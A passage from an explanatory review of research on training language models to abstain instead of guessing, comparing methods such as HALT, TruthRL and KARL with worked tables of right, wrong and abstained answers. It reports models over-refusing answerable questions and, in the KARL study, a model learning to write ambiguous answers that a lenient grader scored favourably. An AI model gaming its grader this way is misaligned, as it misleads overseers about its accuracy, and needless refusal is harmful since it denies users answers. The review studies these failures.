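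Their own score shows larger gains because it penalizes wrong answers differently. The score is the percentage right minus c times the percentage wrong, where c is the unchanged model's ratio of right answers to wrong ones. c is about 2 for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, but only 0.4 for Llama-2-7B on a harder test, where it got 29.3% right. Errors therefore count more when the original model was better, and it is hard to see why they should.

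Some of the lost correct answers evidently result from fine-tuning itself rather than over-refusal. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA without any "I don't know" examples, and its correct answers still fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, while its errors rose from 33.2% to 38.1%.

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that when all the retrieved documents were irrelevant, models often declined questions they could have answered without retrieval. R-Tuning made this problem worse, while fine-tuning on examples that included both useful and irrelevant documents reduced it.

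### Training only on what the model can get right

Ordinary fine-tuning may itself teach models to guess. If the example answers contain facts that the base model never learned, the model practices stating things it doesn't know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of removing such facts from 3,468 training examples.

Recall Rewrite, the main method, uses another language model to split each example answer into claims and write five questions about each one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim stays if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. The other language model then rewrites the example without the claims that fail this test, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

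The filter kept 79% of the factual claims, but it changed Qwen3-4B's behavior drastically. Across 500 biographies, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. However, the model declined to write about 252 people instead of 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. This was still a good tradeoff, because unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, as calculated from these figures. Recall Rewrite did badly on WildHalu, which asks about 500 subjects in areas such as computing, finance and geography, because it lost about 1,900 supported claims to prevent 1,300 unsupported ones.

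UNITcut, an existing method that removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability, did better on this count. On biographies, it prevented about 2,900 unsupported claims and lost only 18 supported ones. On WildHalu, it prevented about 600 unsupported claims and slightly increased the number of supported ones. Becker and colleagues rank Recall Rewrite first because it has the highest precision, but they acknowledge that it gives more cautious answers rather than better ones at the same length. For most uses, UNITcut looks like the better choice.

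*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) combined the two aims from 2023 by training models to give the parts of an answer they can get right and indicate where they become unsure. The base model writes a response to each training prompt, and a larger model, Llama-3-405B, checks it piece by piece against a reference answer or article. The claims in a biography don't depend on each other, so HALT deletes the false ones. In math, code and medical explanations, each step depends on earlier ones, so HALT cuts the response at the first error and writes "Unsure from here".

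One example question is what fraction of a rectangle is filled by a triangle with the same base and height. A cautious training response gives the triangle's area and then stops with "Unsure from here", while a bolder one continues to the answer, one half. The researchers set the level of caution by sampling several responses to each prompt and building the training example from a worse or a better one. Worse responses contain less correct material, so the model learns from them to stop sooner.

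At its cautious setting, HALT raised the share of correct statements from 51% to 87% in a single Llama-3-70B model trained on all four subjects. Completeness, the share of the needed content that the model correctly supplied, was only 25%. According to the abstract, this was 53% of the completeness after ordinary fine-tuning, which must therefore have been about 47%. For every 100 pieces of content needed, these figures imply roughly 47 right and 45 wrong after ordinary fine-tuning, and 25 right and 4 wrong with HALT, or about 41 fewer errors and 22 fewer correct pieces. These counts are rough because they combine averages from four very different subjects.

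Partial answers matter most in long responses, where one mistake would otherwise force the model to discard everything. Franzmeyer and colleagues compared HALT with training a model to answer completely or not at all, using the F1 score, which combines correctness and completeness and has a maximum of 1. On coding with Llama-3-70B, HALT scored 0.41 and the all-or-nothing method 0.19, but ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.44. On biographies with Mistral-7B, HALT scored 0.13 and FactTune 0.20.

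A variant of HALT marks the doubtful parts of a response as uncertain instead of deleting them. On math, medicine and code, its responses were about as complete as those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model, and the unmarked parts were about as reliable as HALT's shorter answers. This seems the most useful version, at least for someone who can check the marked parts. The researchers didn't try it on biographies, because a model could keep adding uncertain claims to a biography without limit. HALT also needs a separately trained model for each level of caution, so users can't set the threshold in the question, which is the approach Kalai and colleagues propose.

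## 2025–2026: reinforcement learning that scores an error below an abstention

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain without "I don't know" labels fixed in advance, which go out of date as the model learns. The model writes new responses throughout training, a grader scores each one, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Whether the model learns to guess or to abstain depends on how the scores for errors and abstentions compare. Researchers can also test whether incentives make models guess by changing only those scores.

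### Scoring answers against each other

Most of these methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from a 2024 paper on training models to do math. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses, often eight.
2. A grader, usually another language model, compares each response with the known answer and gives it a reward.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
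4. It adjusts the parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If all the responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to explain why models trained with a binary reward guess. In a group of two responses to the same question, one is "I don't know" and the other is wrong. A binary reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so both responses get −1 and have an advantage of zero. TruthRL's ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The group's mean reward is then −0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the error has an advantage of −1. Training therefore makes the model more likely to abstain on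 that question.

If the second response had been right, the rewards would have been 0 and +1, and the abstention would have had the negative advantage. In a larger group, an abstention's reward is above the mean exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that the ternary reward therefore sets a fixed confidence threshold of 50%.

### What the ternary reward changed

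Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. These are the averages per 100 questions when the model had no retrieved documents. Abstentions are the questions left after counting right and wrong answers.

| Llama-3.1-8B, four tests | Right | Wrong (error share) | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, prompted | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
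| GRPO, binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| TruthRL (ternary reward) | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

TruthRL made about 33 fewer errors than the unchanged model and gave only one fewer correct answer. R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had answered wrongly, abstained almost as often but was much worse at choosing when to abstain, giving 11 fewer correct answers and 13 more wrong ones than TruthRL.

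The model trained with the binary reward is the fairer comparison, because it shows what the same training could have achieved by rewarding only correct answers. TruthRL gave about 6 fewer correct answers than that model and about 43 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 13% as much harm as a correct answer does good.

This is also the best evidence so far for the incentive account of hallucination. The two GRPO models differ only in the reward, yet one never abstains and the other abstains on nearly half the questions. A reward that gives no credit for abstaining can therefore remove a model's tendency to abstain. The comparison doesn't show that this happened to commercial models, whose developers also use many other kinds of training.

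The model trained with TruthRL also abstained sensibly on other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the unchanged model got 83.0% right. The TruthRL model got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%, while the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3%. Neither method's training had included math, and the R-Tuning model had apparently learned to say "I don't know" to almost anything unfamiliar.

Training on newly generated responses also seems to matter. Wei and colleagues tried direct preference optimization, which trains on fixed pairs of responses, on the same model with retrieved documents. The resulting model averaged 51.1% errors, compared with 18.8% for TruthRL, and gave fewer correct answers. Making new pairs after each round of training reduced errors to 31.7% by the third round, but they rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

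The benefit is smaller for stronger models. For Llama-3.3-70B, TruthRL cut the average share of errors from 28.6% to 21.0% and left the share of correct answers at about 51%.

### When abstaining takes over

The ternary reward can also make a model abstain too much. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with it on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Early in training, abstentions rose quickly and correct answers fell. When the model trained on 64 questions per update, it soon abstained on everything. Every response in a group then got the same reward, so the model could not recover.

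Gao and colleagues trace this to groups that contain only errors and abstentions, which were the most common of the groups that provided any training signal about abstaining. Suppose a group has seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". The abstention's advantage is about 2.6 and each error's is about −0.4, so the update strongly reinforces abstaining. Lowering the reward for abstention from 0 to −0.9 wouldn't change these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. Early in training, the model produces many such groups, including on questions it could have learned to answer.

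The collapse doesn't always happen. Pan and colleagues also used the ternary reward with 64 questions per update, on CRAG, and their model still averaged 67% accuracy after 20 updates.

KARL changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one of its eight responses is correct, correct responses get +1, and errors and abstentions both get −1. If none is correct, abstentions get +1 and errors −1. Wei and colleagues had earlier tried rewarding abstention on questions that the model had failed 256 times before training. This change lowered TruthRL's net score on CRAG, and they suspected that the labels for those questions had gone out of date. KARL reassesses whether the model can answer a question each time it samples a group of responses.

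Training has two stages:

- In the first stage, half of the questions use the new reward and half use a binary one. The binary half teaches the model nothing from groups of errors and abstentions, which weakens the push toward abstaining while the model learns to answer more questions.
- In the second stage, all questions use the new reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

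When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage couldn't bring abstention back because there were no abstentions left to reward. When the first stage used only the new reward, the final model got 36.0% of questions right, compared with 42.7% for an even mixture of the two.

KARL penalizes a model for abstaining if at least one of its eight responses to the question is correct. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly will get at least one right in eight attempts 57% of the time, so KARL can penalize it for abstaining on a question that it usually gets wrong. With four responses per group, a correct one is less likely, and the model abstained on 56.8% of questions, compared with 40.6% with eight. Increasing the group size from eight to sixteen made almost no difference.

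The training questions also need to be hard enough. After training on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, the model abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

*TIAR* also uses the group's success rate, but it keeps the ternary reward and only adds 1 − 2p to each abstention's advantage, where p is the share of attempted answers that were right. A harder question already has a lower p, so Pan and colleagues seem mistaken when they argue that a fixed threshold treats all questions as equally difficult. Their adjustment also changes sign at p = 50%, so it strengthens the existing preference between answering and abstaining instead of moving the threshold. In a single training run, it beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to what chance would produce.

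### The grader can spoil the result

All these rewards depend on a grader that can distinguish correct answers, errors and abstentions. When Wei and colleagues replaced TruthRL's language-model grader with simple rules, the trained model got almost no questions right and 3.6% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Simple rules often reject a correct answer because its wording differs from the reference, so the model is rarely rewarded for correct answers and learns to abstain.

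A language model used as the grader can instead be too lenient. Gao and colleagues found that when the grader alone sorted responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining, the model being trained began to write ambiguous ones. The grader counted these as correct if they contained the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't, so the trained model could guess without risking the penalty for an error. Gao and colleagues therefore first search for phrases such as "I don't know" and use the grader only for the remaining responses.

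### Which model is best depends on the cost of an error

The table gives the results from *KARL* for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. The last three columns are scores newly calculated from the published percentages. Each score is the percentage right minus c times the percentage wrong, where c is the penalty for an error relative to the credit for a correct answer. A model that always abstains scores zero.

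| | Right | Abstained | Wrong | c = 0.25 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, prompted | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 24.9 | −16.6 | −71.9 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 | 0 | 43.7 | 45.4 | 12.6 | −31.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 38.5 | 26.0 | 9.3 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 32.0 | 23.4 | 11.9 |

Among the three trained models, the one that always answers is best if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.5 times the value of a correct answer. KARL is best between 0.5 and 1.5 times that value, and the ternary model is best above 1.5. But if the penalty is more than about three times that value, all three do worse than a model that never answers. Errors on medical or legal questions may well be that harmful, in which case none of these models abstains often enough.

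KARL scores higher than the ternary model at c = 1, the value that the ternary reward uses in training. The ternary model therefore abstained too often even by the standard it was trained on, which fits the account of early training above.

Gao and colleagues emphasize that KARL gave 4 more correct answers than the unchanged model and 39 fewer wrong ones. Compared with the binary model, it gave about 14 fewer correct answers and 27 fewer wrong ones. Reinforcement learning can evidently make the original model answer many more questions correctly, but KARL gives up most of that gain to reduce errors.

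The exact boundaries shouldn't be taken too seriously. KARL's first stage alone is narrowly best around 0.5, and a version that uses the binary reward for three quarters of the first-stage questions is best from about 1.1 to 2.0. With Qwen2.5-7B, the other model in the paper, KARL is the best of the three only between about 0.3 and 0.75.

The training data also matters. Gao and colleagues trained all of these models on Natural Questions, whereas Wei and colleagues trained the original TruthRL on CRAG. The original got 43.8% of Natural Questions right and 30.9% wrong, so it was much less cautious than the version in *KARL*, though both used the same reward.

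Gao and colleagues rank the models by a "reliability" score, which puts KARL first in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four tests. With all shares written as fractions of 1, the formula simplifies to

reliability = 1 − errors − abstentions².

As a result, replacing an error with an abstention raises the score while the model abstains on less than half of the questions, but lowers it after that. The ternary model abstains on 53.6%, so it would score higher if it replaced a few abstentions with errors.

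### Letting the user set the threshold

No single model suits every use, because some errors do more harm than others, and changing the reward is a clumsy way to adjust a model. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error on multiple-choice medical questions, and raised the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.3. A model with 2 billion parameters went from never abstaining to always abstaining, while one with 4 billion went from abstaining on 0% of questions to 41%. The test had only about 100 questions.

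Each setting also needs a new training run. To train one model that works at any threshold, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the threshold in the question. They drew a random threshold for each training question, told the model what it was, and set the penalty for errors to match. This failed with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Its abstention rate hardly changed with the stated threshold, and the model abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues blame noisy training. The size of the penalties probably contributed, since the penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 50% but 99 points at 99%. A larger model might learn to follow the threshold, but this experiment does not support the idea that stating it is enough.

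Their second approach worked much better. The model gives an answer along with its confidence, p, that the answer is correct. A separate rule then replaces the answer with "I don't know" if p is below the user's threshold. To train the model for every threshold at once, Wu and colleagues averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1, after rescaling it so that penalties couldn't become huge. The result is simple:

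reward = 2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 30% earns an average reward of 0.09, stating 90% loses 0.27, and stating zero earns nothing. The expected reward is always highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. That maximum rises with the chance of being right, so the model still gains by finding better answers.

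The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems. With the threshold at zero, the model got 39.5% right, compared with 36.1% after training with a binary reward. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that learning to state its confidence made the model less accurate. Users who want fewer errors can raise the threshold, depending on how many correct answers they are willing to give up.

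Wu and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 at reducing hallucination, scoring 0.806 to GPT-5's 0.207. The score is the logarithm of how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves, averaged over all thresholds. It equals the logarithm of the model's average confidence when it is right divided by its average confidence when it is wrong. The small model was about 2.2 times as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, and GPT-5 was about 1.2 times as confident.

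However, GPT-5 solved 68.0% of the problems, while this version of the small model solved 38.5%. Averaged over the thresholds, GPT-5 gave about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with 1.4 for the small model. GPT-5 was therefore more reliable, even though the small model was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues also trained versions that state a confidence for each step of a solution, so users can see which steps are doubtful. The training data labeled only the final answer as right or wrong. The best version used the lowest step confidence as the confidence of the whole solution, which encouraged the model to identify the weakest step. It separated right steps from wrong ones better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but only 54% of its steps were right, compared with 89% for Gemini.

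Factual questions are a harder test, because the model trained only on math. It got 5.8% of SimpleQA questions right, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than before training, and nearly as well as GPT-5's by the logarithmic measure (0.411, compared with 0.498 for GPT-5). Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects.

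The model's ranking of its answers transferred, but its confidence was still off by about 46 percentage points on average. A calculation from the published scores shows that, with a threshold of 50%, it would have answered at least 40% of the questions wrongly. A user who sets that threshold expects most of the answers the model gives to be right. To meet that expectation on factual questions, the method would probably need to train on them too.

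### What the developers disclose

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises "a significant step up on factuality and coding", and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the same model, has a section on hallucinations. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors than its predecessor without losing accuracy, much as TruthRL did with Llama-3.3-70B. A ternary reward could explain this result, but so could greater knowledge combined with fine-tuning on examples of abstention.

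Google's Gemini 4 Carbon makes few errors on AA-Omniscience and leaves many questions unanswered. Penalizing errors during training would produce this pattern, but so could other methods. To tell which was used, outsiders would need to know the reward for each kind of response and, ideally, see results for the same model trained only for accuracy.
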